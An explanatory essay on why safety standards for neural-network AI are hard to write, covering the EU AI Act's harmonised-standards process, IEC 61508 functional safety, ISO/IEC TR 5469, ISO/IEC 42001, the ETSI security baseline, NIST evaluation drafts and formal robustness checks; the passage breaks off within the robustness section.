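# Writing safety and reliability standards for AI systems whose behaviour is not well explained

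## What a safety standard must specify, and why explanation matters to it

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets requirements for a product, process or organisation, and often specifies how to check that they are met. Some standards are extremely detailed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), gives the example of the US federal standard for child car seats, which runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies the temperature (71 to 82 °C) at which a laboratory washes the test dummy's clothes. The standard can be this detailed because engineers understand how a seat protects a child and which tests are relevant to that protection.

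Artificial intelligence (AI) is different because developers can measure what most current systems do far better than they can explain why they do it. These systems use neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples. Legislators still want safety standards for them, and the European Union (EU) has based much of its AI law on the expectation that such standards will be written. It remains unclear whether requirements based on testing can substitute for the knowledge of the product that standards rely on in other fields.

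### Who writes standards, and how they gain legal force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works through national members. According to ISO, these members nominate experts, who draft and review texts in technical committees until there is enough agreement for a vote. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology, and the two bodies have written AI standards together since 2017. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, often adopt the international standards. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, has published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

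A standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. A law or a contract can change that, and the EU has a particular way of doing so. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places "essential requirements" on high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices or education, and states them in broad terms. The detail comes later, in steps that Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, set out:

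1. The European Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request.
2. Experts in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC write a draft.
3. National standards bodies comment on it, and the experts revise.
4. The national bodies vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission assesses the text against its request and the law, and if satisfied cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

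Citation makes the document a harmonised standard in the full legal sense and brings the presumption of conformity, so authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the matching legal requirement. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to an authority that doubts the product, which must then show that it does not conform. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, stress that this effect comes from the citation and not from the standard itself. A company may ignore the standard and interpret the law itself, but it must then defend its interpretation without the presumption.

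Someone also has to check the product, a step called conformity assessment. Either the maker or an outside body may do this, depending on the product and the law.

### Process, performance and design requirements

A standard may contain design, performance and process requirements. For example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement because it fixes how the maker builds the table. "The table shall stay upright and unbroken under a stated load" is a performance requirement because it fixes what the table must do when tested. "The workshop shall record every complaint about a collapsed table and review the records each month" is a process requirement because it fixes what the organisation must do.

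The design and performance examples come, lightly adapted, from the Directives, Part 2, the drafting rules for standards committees (ISO/IEC, 2021). Under these rules, committees should specify performance wherever possible, so that a maker who can reach the required strength with three steel legs is free to do so. They should also leave out most requirements on manufacturing and test the finished product instead, with exceptions for cases such as pressure vessels, where an inspector may need to watch the work. ISO/IEC also warn that performance tests can become long and expensive, and that committees must take care not to omit an important feature from the list of things to measure. Such omissions are much harder to avoid for a product whose important features nobody has identified than for a table.

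Every kind of requirement has to be "objectively verifiable". ISO/IEC include the phrase in their definition of a requirement and rule out wording such as "sufficiently strong", because two honest inspectors could disagree about it. Two laboratories should reach the same verdict on the same product, and a manufacturer should be able to predict that verdict before paying for the test. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, show how detailed such requirements can be. EU specifications for diagnostic tests, for conditions such as HIV, set the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts perform them, the measurements to record and the thresholds for acceptance.

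A stricter rule in the Directives bars standards from specifying a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee is no substitute for such a test. A committee therefore needs a test before it can require a neural network to be reliable.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) also calls for objectively verifiable criteria "where applicable", along with methods for testing, across ten areas that include accuracy, robustness and human oversight. For accuracy, it expects providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics and levels, but it does not set the levels itself. Pouget and colleagues point out that food safety experts can often name a number, such as a maximum lead content in parts per million, which a non-expert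 can then apply. They doubt that people writing AI standards will find comparable numbers, because the field is too varied and lacks decades of experience with settled product types.

### Learned behaviour, and two things called explanation

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, using a very large number of examples. Developers choose the examples, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but they do not write the rules the finished network uses to tell a cat from a dog. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, where people write the instructions by hand.

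Pouget and Zuhdi compare conventional software to an engine because engineers can take it apart, check each component against its intended behaviour and then validate the combination. They argue that most machine learning systems are more like the human body. An inspector can read every weight in an image-processing network and still not know what it will do with the next image.

In this field, "explanation" can mean either of two things. Explanatory understanding is knowing why a system behaves as it does well enough to predict its behaviour in untested conditions, as a civil engineer can for a steel beam. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a single output, produced afterwards by a separate method, such as a coloured overlay marking the parts of a photograph that supposedly led a network to answer "dog". The overlay may not reflect how the network computed its answer, and even if it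 does, it applies only to that photograph.

A standard that required post-hoc explanations would not necessarily help the people who wrote it understand why a system behaves as it does. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that current explanations of AI decisions can create an illusion of accountability while the true reasons are not properly scrutinised. Some safety documents already call for more than post-hoc explanations. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi (2026) examined four publications on automated driving safety and identified clauses that explicitly or implicitly require explanatory evidence. One of the four, ISO/PAS 8800, lists techniques for analysing cause and effect. Classifying the clauses involved judgement, since such documents usually specify an outcome and leave the method open.

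### What standard writers use explanation for

Understanding why a system behaves as it does helps standards writers see which hazards to test for, justify extending a test result to untested conditions, and tell which design measures will reduce a risk.

A pressure relief valve sits on a boiler or tank and opens when the pressure inside passes a set limit, so that steam or gas escapes before the vessel bursts. An image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories, can also serve a safety function. For example, it might be used to check images from a factory camera for a person standing near a press, so that the press can stop in time.

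The standard's writers can identify the valve's hazards from how it works. A spring holds a disc against a seat. The spring can weaken, the disc can stick, or the passage can be too narrow to let enough steam out, and each possibility suggests a test. The writers can't derive a similar list for the classifier. They can guess at poor lighting or unusual clothing, but the network may rely on something no one would guess. *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards* (Pouget, 2023) mentions networks that learned to recognise the background of an image instead of the object in it, and others that relied on pixel patterns too faint for people to see. The reliance on faint patterns surprised researchers, who found it only when someone thought to test for it.

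**Extending a result.** With a little physics, tests of a few valves can cover a whole design. For each test valve, engineers calculate a coefficient of discharge, which is the measured flow divided by the flow that theory predicts for an ideal nozzle. A certification procedure published by the Wisconsin Legislature calls for nine valves of a design, three in each of three sizes, with the valves of each size set to different pressures. All nine coefficients must lie within 5% of their average, and the certified coefficient is 0.90 times that average. If the average were 0.80, each coefficient would have to fall between 0.76 and 0.84, and the certified coefficient would be 0.72. If a valve falls outside the range, the observer has two more tested in its place, up to four extra valves in all, and continued failure is grounds for refusing the design. The certified coefficient is then used to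 rate every size and set pressure of that design, including combinations that no laboratory has tested.

Nine tests can support all those ratings because engineers know how flow depends on pressure and on the area of the opening. They also know the limits of this reasoning. The National Board, the US organisation of boiler and pressure vessel inspectors, cautions that its listed capacities are based on tests of valves discharging into the open air and may not apply when there is pressure on the outlet side.

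Nothing comparable connects the classifier's tested images to its untested ones. Suppose it gets 9,950 of 10,000 test images right. If future images come from the same source in the same mix, the assessor can use statistics to estimate its accuracy on them, within limits. But if the factory repaints its floor, and the classifier had partly learned to recognise "dark shape on grey concrete", its error rate could jump. The assessor has no equation for predicting whether it will or by how much. The assessor can test the classifier on the new floor, but someone first has to suspect that the floor matters.

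**Choosing a remedy.** A valve that passes too little steam needs a larger opening, and an engineer can calculate how much larger. If a classifier fails on the new floor, adding pictures of that floor and retraining often helps. But retraining can shift weights throughout the network, so the classifier may improve on one kind of picture and get worse on another, and only new tests will reveal the loss. A standard could instead require a separate safeguard, such as a light barrier that stops the press whenever anything crosses it. Engineers can explain how the barrier lowers the risk without explaining the network, but this works only for hazards that have such a safeguard.

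Testing still matters when engineers understand how a device works. Early in the history of relief valves, the National Board sponsored tests at Ohio State University that compared the capacities stamped on valves with their actual capacities. The differences were large, and the Board's members resolved that makers should build valves to recognised standards and demonstrate their performance by test. Knowing how a valve works had not been enough to ensure that the stamped capacities were accurate. But that understanding does let engineers apply the results of a small number of tests to many situations.

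### Pouget's case that the standards may not be feasible

Hadrien Pouget, then an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had written technical papers on verifying AI systems. In the article cited above, published in January 2023 just before European drafting was due to start, he argued that effective standards for neural networks in high-risk uses might be technically impossible given what was known at the time.

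Pouget argued that harmonised standards have to set tests that a system must pass and describe how developers should build it. For state-of-the-art neural networks, developers do not know how to make systems that reliably respect safety and fundamental rights, or how to test whether a system does. These systems keep failing in ways nobody thought to check. Users got ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to produce potentially dangerous content within hours, although its developers had worked to prevent it. Pouget considered the available explanation tools too weak for human oversight and explainability to solve the problem. He cited a 2020 study which found that two well-known tools, LIME and SHAP, could be abused to make untrustworthy models look reliable.

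His most telling point is that a driver-assistance system misses a stop sign because no adequate test or practice exists, not because engineers skipped a known test or ignored an established practice. A standards committee normally writes down what a field has already learned, so it has nothing to write down if leading engineers have no solution. The Commission's own request defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include research at an experimental stage.

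Pouget foresaw three outcomes. In the first, standards would be weak because the committees would adopt the imperfect tests at hand, some of which could be gamed, and dangerous systems would reach the market with a presumption of conformity. He thought this might be the most likely result if the work stayed entirely with the standards bodies, because of industry's influence in them. In the second, the standards would be too vague to help anyone or would never be finished, so assessors and national authorities would decide case by case, slowly and inconsistently. In the third, the EU would accept that some systems cannot meet the law's requirements. It would set standards so general and demanding that they excluded neural networks from many uses, and a developer who wanted an exception would have to prove that the system met them. Pouget leaned towards this last course, which he thought might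 be the only viable one "barring leaps in knowledge within the next few years".

Pouget allowed that existing tools might suffice in narrow, low-risk applications if standards tailored them to the application, and he expected requirements for monitoring and record-keeping to help weed out bad systems anywhere. His evidence, a series of surprising failures, proves that earlier tests missed some problems. It does not show how much they missed, and an incomplete test may still screen out most of the danger. How much confidence is "sufficient" for a high-risk use is partly a judgement about acceptable risk, and Pouget did not give a figure.

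The forecast about unfinished standards has come true, at least on timing. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators named the delay in the standards among their reasons for amending the AI Act. On content, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) predicts that the accuracy standards will mostly support procedural compliance and leave the key choices to providers. Neither the delay nor the prediction establishes that better standards are impossible, since committees run late for many reasons.

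Bisconti and Galisai accept that many AI systems have no mechanistic explanation that would pass as engineering proof of safety, but they argue that repeatable tests, statistical assurance and structured arguments linking each claim to its evidence can take its place. They think general standards should define the methods and the form of the evidence, while sector standards set the thresholds. A medical tool and a retail chatbot could then go through the same kind of test but have to meet very different thresholds.

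## How established safety standards rely on knowing how a product works

A light barrier that stops a factory press performs a safety function, which means it brings the machine to a safe state when something goes wrong. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system performing such functions correctly. Most functional safety standards descend from IEC 61508, a seven-part standard that the IEC first published in 1998 and revised in 2010.

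Engineers once had similar doubts about all software. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety* that safety logic ran until the 1980s on electromechanical relays, whose behaviour was fairly easy to follow and verify. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists objected that software was less transparent, could hide faults for long periods and was too easy to change. IEC 61508 allowed programmable controllers but set requirements meant to keep their programs simple enough to check.

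### From a hazard to a failure target

Work on a safety function begins with studying the equipment it will protect. For example, the people who design, run and maintain a chemical reactor meet to identify ways it could depart from normal operation, such as a pressure rise that the ordinary controls fail to stop. They estimate how often each departure would happen and how much harm it would do, and compare the result with the risk that the company or the law accepts. If the risk is too high, they need a safety function to reduce it to the accepted level, such as "shut the feed valve when the pressure passes a limit".

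The size of the gap determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL). There are four levels, each with a numerical range for dangerous failures:

| Level | Function needed less than once a year: failures per demand | Function needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1 million to 10 million hours |
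| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Suppose the pressure rises out of control once every two years and the function fails on 1 in 200 of those occasions, which is within the SIL 2 range. The dangerous event then happens about once every 400 years.

Engineers calculate such a figure from the failure rates of sensors, controllers and valves, combined according to how the parts depend on one another, rather than by watching the finished reactor. If a pressure sensor misses 1 demand in 100, and either of two such sensors can shut the valve, both will miss about 1 demand in 10,000, provided they fail independently. A single blocked pipe could stop both from detecting the pressure, and engineers can look for that shared pipe because they know how the plant fits together. So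 even the numerical part of the standard relies on understanding how the plant works.

### Failures that the calculation leaves out

The calculation covers random hardware failures, such as a corroded contact, but not systematic failures, which have a definite cause in the design, manufacture or procedures and continue until someone removes that cause. If a programmer enters a limit of 16 bar instead of 10, every copy of the program will react too late every time, so a second controller running the same program adds no protection against this error.

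Lundteigen explains that reliability calculations cannot always include such faults, so the standard prescribes methods meant to make their effect negligible compared with the SIL target. Its tables mark each measure, at each SIL, as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, not recommended or having no recommendation. Documenting every development step, for example, is mandatory at all four levels, but the required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 to high at SIL 4.

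IEC 61508 combines a performance requirement (the failure target) with many process and design requirements. Its tables grade a measure's effectiveness only as low, medium or high and do not estimate how many faults the measure removes. It takes professional judgement to decide whether software developed with the SIL 3 methods is good enough for SIL 3.

That judgement depends heavily on how much an inspector can work out by reading the program. In its guide to techniques for the standard's first edition, IEC (2000) rated the programming language C as not recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4. It rated C as highly recommended at all four levels if developers used a restricted subset, a coding standard and tools that analyse a program without running it.

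The guide also accepted successful service as evidence for a software module if the specification was unchanged, the pattern of use was known and there had been no safety-related failures. Even then, IEC expected such evidence to be enough on its own only in rare cases, so it served mostly as a supplement to inspection.

### Checking software from the part to the whole

Lundteigen follows one requirement, that the software shall trip the reactor on high pressure, through the stages of design. In the architecture, the pressure reading enters through a safety input module, a safety controller runs the logic, and an output module commands the valve. In the detailed design, the sensor is PT-101, on rack 1, card 2, channel 5, and the valve is XV-101, on card 4, channel 2 of the same rack. Someone then writes or configures the code.

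Testing runs in the opposite direction from design. Engineers test each module alone, then the modules together, then the system, which they finally validate against the original requirement. They draw the process as a V, with design going down the left side and testing up the right. The modules have to be small for this to work. In its guide, IEC called for modules with a single well-defined task and for subprograms with one entry and one exit, typically two to four screens long.

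Assessors work through the same stages. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, publishes a 43-item checklist on the software life cycle, including four items on the safety requirements, four on planning the validation, eighteen on design and development, and three on integration with the hardware. The documents from these stages let an assessor check which requirement a piece of code serves and which test covers a given requirement.

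### What IEC 61508 actually recommends about AI

IEC 61508-3, which covers software, recommends against using artificial intelligence at the higher integrity levels. Pouget and Zuhdi attribute this to the difficulty of verifying an AI system's functions and components in detail. Lundteigen makes the stronger claim that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, but under the rules for the standard's tables, a developer may still use a measure marked "not recommended" if they justify the choice.

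The row in the table also covers less than either account suggests. It is about "artificial intelligence fault correction", which IEC's guide described as software that forecasts and corrects faults in a running system, using rules that developers might derive directly from the specification. The works the guide cited date from the 1980s. The committee is very unlikely to have had in mind a neural network that recognises people near a press.

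Deleting the row would change little, because much of the rest of the standard is also hard for a neural network to meet. Lundteigen lists four properties from the standard that are hard to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and understandability, and predictable behaviour.

### Where a learned model breaks the chain

ISO and IEC examined the problem in technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report identifies the problem at three points in the V-model.

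A learned model usually has training examples and a measure of error in place of a written specification of its task. Someone who writes "detect all pedestrians on the road" must still define a pedestrian, and the report gives a person in a wheelchair as a case that a definition could miss. However, existing standards for industrial safety sensors define person detection partly through measurements, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. The report notes that developers can use this definition whatever technology the product uses. A committee can specify some learned functions this way if it can measure their output.

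A learned model also has no parts that engineers can check separately. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design the remedy for each hazard so that it does not interfere with the others, and verify it on its own. The remedy for a hazard in a learned model may be a batch of extra training images. Engineers cannot verify that remedy on its own, because retraining can disrupt the model's behaviour in other situations.

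Neural networks also break the trace from requirement to code. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the program their tests have run, and IEC 61508 includes targets such as running every branch. A branch is a point where the program does one thing or another, so each branch usually corresponds to a distinction the designers cared about. Neural networks typically have few or no branches, so processing a single photograph can run nearly every line of the program. A tester may therefore reach 100% coverage and still know almost nothing about how the network will handle the next photograph.

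Railway engineers reached much the same diagnosis in a draft amendment to EN 50716, their European software standard. CENELEC circulated the draft in April 2026. The text on iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* page lists four challenges that the drafters are not yet confident anyone can solve, even with techniques now under development: getting sufficiently complete and accurate training data, verifying the trained software, validating that it has learned the correct function, and dealing with adversarial attacks and the lack of causal reasoning. They also observe that machine learning is attractive mainly because it can handle cases nobody defined beforehand, and that this ability makes validation hard. The amendment adds guidance but no new technical requirements, partly because the drafters found no mature standards to refer to.

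Much of the old method still applies to the software around the model. The libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic and the program that runs it on a chip are conventional software. An appendix to TR 5469 goes through the IEC 61508-3 tables row by row and finds that most of the measures also apply to AI components. The exceptions are mostly in coding standards, static analysis, structural coverage and formal proof. These measures work for the libraries but are difficult to apply to the learned model, which detects whether a person is in the picture.

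### The comparison with machinery and medical devices

Pouget and Zuhdi compare AI standards with those for machinery and medical devices, where manufacturers reduce risk in a fixed order. Manufacturers first make the design itself safer, for instance by rounding the edges of a surgical instrument, then add guards, and then warn the user. The amount of work required depends on the risk level, which ISO 26262 expresses as automotive safety integrity levels for cars and IEC 62304 expresses as safety classes for medical software.

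These standards apply when a product contains AI, but they offer little guidance on how to evaluate the AI. Pouget and Zuhdi found in 2024 that the standards written for AI had not filled this gap. They cite a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that rated eight promising AI standards, all of them middling or poor for maturity and level of detail. IEEE 7001, one of the more detailed documents, defines five measurable tiers of transparency but does not tie them to risk, so a maker cannot use it to tell which tier a product needs.

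Regulators can approve a learned model without understanding how it works internally. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices received the CE mark, which indicates conformity with EU rules, although no standard covered AI in medical devices. More than half were for radiology. Pouget and Zuhdi attribute the approvals to narrow applications and closed, well-defined datasets, which let regulators know the context, inputs and outputs well enough to reach a judgement. Checking whether those judgements were right would take evidence of how the devices performed afterwards. The approach is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have no single intended use to judge them against.

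### What TR 5469 offers in place of component-level understanding

TR 5469 classifies uses of AI on two scales. One is how close the AI is to the safety function. At the near end, the AI is part of the function and can make automated decisions. Further away, it only runs diagnostics, or only helps engineers during development. At the far end, it has no effect on safety because designers have isolated it from the safety function.

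The other scale rates how well engineers can assure the technology. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are insufficient for Class II, but developers can identify extra methods to cover what is missing. Class III covers technology for which no adequate set of methods is known, and the report offers no solution for it unless the AI is isolated from the safety function. Complex neural networks belong in Class II or Class III.

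For Class II, the report suggests several substitutes for understanding the model. The simplest is to give the model less to do. In one example, a warehouse robot uses a neural network only to turn camera images into a map of distances. Conventional software then builds a three-dimensional view from the map and stops the motor if anything is too close. An assessor can compare the estimated distances with measured ones, which is much easier than assessing a network that determines when the robot stops.

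Another option is to put a conventional monitor around the model. The monitor may switch to a simple back-up, such as cutting the power, or hold the model's output within safe limits. IEC's guide from 2000 already described a "safety bag", an independent computer that ensures only that the main computer acts safely, even if not correctly. A monitor suits a robot arm, since engineers can calculate a safe speed without knowing why the model chose a particular movement. It suits perception less well. Conventional software that could reliably tell when a network had missed a pedestrian would itself be a good pedestrian detector, and developers usually turn to a network because they lack one. TR 5469 states that supervision is sometimes infeasible, and that tight limits can result in a model that merely imitates its limiter. A human supervisor may not help either. In one example, a driver who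 has not noticed black ice takes over because the car seems to be going too carefully.

The report's other main substitute is evidence about data. Developers start from the hazard analysis and then ask four things of their datasets:

- whether every safety-relevant scenario appears in the data
- whether the test data include all reasonable variations of each one
- whether there are enough examples, and enough diversity among them
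- whether the model's results stay stable when an input changes in ways that should not matter.

This restores part of the broken trace, since an assessor can follow a hazard to the images that represent it, but no further. TR 5469 acknowledges that training on even a well-designed dataset may not produce the intended behaviour. It describes explanation as the more difficult route. If developers could fully explain a model's behaviour, they could in theory treat the model as Class I, but the report considers it impractical to demand a full explanation for every Class II system.

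The report gives few quantities. It tells developers to derive the amount of test data from the target failure rate, but does not give a minimum, an acceptable error rate for a given SIL or a required success rate for a monitor. Its automotive example addresses how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. It describes how to select and label pictures, with two people annotating each image and a third checking a random 10%, but does not state how many pictures are enough. The developer also has considerable freedom to decide whether the available methods are good enough for Class II, which is the most important decision. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a commentary on the report, still describes how to verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical systems as an open question.

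TR 5469 is a technical report, which contains information but no requirements, so a maker cannot claim conformity with it. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to make that possible. Part 1 is to contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. Work formally began in May 2024 with the registration of Part 1. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series keeps the scope of TR 5469: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a development tool. ISO/IEC record that the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed the whole series as under development in July. Even once published, the series will be a technical specification,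 which Pouget and Zuhdi describe as a precursor that committees use when significant uncertainty remains.

### Road vehicles and aircraft

IEC 61508 hardly covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the function is not good enough for the situation. For example, a car's camera system can miss an overturned lorry without any part failing. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such hazards in road vehicles. Its users sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then use analysis, simulation and road tests to shrink the hazardous groups. This approach fits learned models well because it applies even when no component is broken. Hazardous situations that nobody has thought of are the hardest to address, and for these manufacturers must set and justify their own targets for how much testing is enough.

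ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles, builds on this work and includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. It calls for AI-specific safety requirements, evidence about datasets, and a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough. It largely lets developers choose their methods.

Aviation regulators have put more weight on restricting what the AI is allowed to do. The 2020 roadmap from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, distinguishes three levels (summarised in NTNU, 2024): AI that assists a person, AI that works with a person, and AI that operates autonomously. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only the first two. It asks applicants for "learning assurance", which means defining the operating conditions, showing that the data represent them, and showing that the trained model performs well on unseen data and remains stable under small changes. SAE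 International, which writes aerospace standards, has been working with its European counterpart EUROCAE on a process standard for models that finish training before they enter service; a model that kept learning in flight would differ from the one that assessors had tested.

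## What AI standards now require

IEC 61508 contains a table of failure rates, but the documents that adapt its approach to AI leave most of the numbers to the developer. Since 2023, committees have produced many standards specifically for AI, which could have set those numbers.

The clauses in these standards fall into four kinds. Process clauses are the process requirements described earlier, and documentation clauses require an organisation to write something down. A performance requirement consists of a measurement clause, which specifies how to measure a property of the system, and a threshold clause, which sets the result the system must reach. An inspector of relief valves needs both a measurement (the coefficient of discharge) and a threshold (the 5% band). Without the threshold, the inspector would know how much steam a valve passes but have no grounds for rejecting it.

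### Management systems and risk management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI work. It belongs to the same family as ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and outside bodies certify organisations against it. Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI, consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, audit its own work and have management review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must record its reason for leaving any of them out.

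One of these controls requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates an AI system, and to specify criteria for doing so, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not supply the criteria. Suppose two companies make the camera system that stops a factory press when a person comes near. One accepts a miss rate of 1 person in 50 and the other 1 in 50,000. Both could hold the certificate if each had assessed the risk, justified its figure and followed its own procedure. The certificate is therefore evidence about the company rather than the camera system.

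ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, applies the general risk management guideline ISO 31000 to AI. It lists typical sources of AI risk and explains how to consider them at each stage of a system's life. It makes recommendations but sets no requirements.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are usually those of the organisation. This is one of the main complaints of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, which has assessed existing AI standards several times as possible supports for the AI Act. Unlike the study of eight standards described above, the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from 2024, has no scores. It compares international work with what the Act needs in each of the ten areas of the Commission's request, and describes six qualities that standards for the Act should have:

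- They address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.
- They concern AI products and systems as well as the organisations behind them.
- They are prescriptive and clear enough for someone to verify compliance.
- They apply across sectors, with additions for particular sectors or types of system.
- They reflect the state of the art.
- They fit together without gaps.

The JRC found shortcomings in existing ISO/IEC work on several of these points. Much of that work protects the objectives of organisations that use AI, and a company can protect those while its product harms other people. Its data quality measures serve broad organisational goals and are not tied to the specific risks of a system. Many modern systems, including generative AI, fall outside the existing standards. The JRC also pointed out that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity,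 so ISO/IEC 23894 cannot give one in its present form. It was more positive about transparency, where it thought a forthcoming ISO/IEC taxonomy could be a solid foundation, and about robustness, where ISO/IEC had begun to cover techniques for some types of system.

The JRC judged the standards only against a European law that most of them were not written to serve, so a poor result does not mean that ISO/IEC 42001 is a bad management standard. The brief also predates several documents that deal more directly with products and tests.

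### A security baseline with 72 provisions

ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications and related technology, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) in December 2025. The standard has 13 principles and 72 numbered provisions, covering a system's life from design to disposal. Some provisions are obligations and others are recommendations.

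Most of the provisions concern processes and documents. Organisations must train their staff in AI security, keep an inventory of models and data, analyse how an attacker might proceed, record where public training data came from and prepare a plan for incidents.

A few provisions are design requirements that an assessor can check with a yes or no. For example, developers must publish a cryptographic hash for each model component they release. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Altering the file changes the code, so a recipient can confirm that the file is genuine. Developers must also keep training and development in separate, protected environments. These rules concern files and computers, which security engineers understand well, so people can write and check them without knowing how a neural network reaches its answers.

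The provisions are vaguer the more directly they concern the model's behaviour. Developers and operators must ensure that systems can withstand adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to cause errors), unexpected inputs and failures. ETSI does not specify a type or strength of attack, so two assessors could easily disagree about whether a system meets this requirement. Developers must test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and operators must test again before deployment, but ETSI does not set a result that the model must achieve. When the analysis reveals a risk, the operator chooses controls based on cost and other considerations, in line with its "corporate risk tolerance". ETSI also cautions that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk after organisations apply controls.

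### Standards for testing

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. Part 2, a technical specification from 2025, gives an overview of how to apply established software testing standards to these systems. Other parts in the programme cover verification and validation, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and the quality of systems that generate text. The series provides methods for planning and designing tests, but the tester or the customer decides which results are acceptable.

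NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, groups voluntary activities under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It calls for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, but does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in January 2026. The draft covers automated tests that give a language model a fixed set of tasks and score its answers. It includes practices for choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The centre considers consistent practices in this area to be only beginning to emerge.

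AI 800-3, a companion document from February, addresses what a benchmark score means. If a model answers 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly, its accuracy on that benchmark is exactly 80%, but its accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents is uncertain, because a different 100 might have been easier or harder. NIST used data from 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks to illustrate a statistical method for estimating accuracy on the wider range. In many cases the method estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do, but it does not help anyone decide whether 80% is enough.

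NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, gives the user even more freedom. It sets out a four-stage method for building a customised assessment from separate events, as in a decathlon. The organisation starts from its own objectives and selects the events and tools that will produce data on them. NIST allows this flexibility because AI has so many different uses. However, two organisations using the framework on the same product may measure different things and have no common result to compare.

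NIST also prepares "zero drafts", proposals that it gives to standards bodies to speed up their work. The two pilot topics are AI testing and documentation. NIST lists the testing draft as an outline, less advanced than the documentation draft, and intends it as an overarching framework that will work alongside the ISO/IEC testing standards.

Governments' AI institutes also prefer to give guidance on methods rather than verdicts. A best-practice document from their international network (NAAIMES, 2026) covers automated evaluations but excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes red teaming and evaluations of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, because agents raise additional questions, such as reliability. An agent that always completes the same eight tasks out of ten gets the same average score as one that completes each of the ten on 80% of its attempts,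 but a user can rely on the first for those eight tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents researchers' findings on agent reliability as directly relevant to the draft.

### Robustness, the most detailed case

Of these documents, the ISO/IEC 24029 series is the closest to a conventional product test. It covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they maintain their performance when inputs or conditions change. Part 2, published in 2023, uses formal methods, which prove a property mathematically. Part 3, still a draft in December 2025, uses statistical methods.

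A typical property for Part 2 is stability. A network is stable at a picture x if it gives the same answer for x and for every picture that differs from x by no more than a set amount ε (epsilon) in any pixel. Nobody could test all those pictures one by one, so a formal tool calculates with ranges.

For example, suppose a network scores two pixel values, a and b, as 3a − 2b, where a positive score means "person". In the original picture a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, so the score is 0.9 and the network detects a person. If each pixel can change by at most ε = 0.1, a can fall to 0.4 and b can rise to 0.4, so the lowest possible score is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. This is still positive, which proves that no permitted change can hide the person. If ε is 0.2, the lowest score is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, and the network can miss the person.

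Real tools carry such ranges through every layer of a network. The ranges may become wider than the true ones, and the tool then fails to prove a property that holds.

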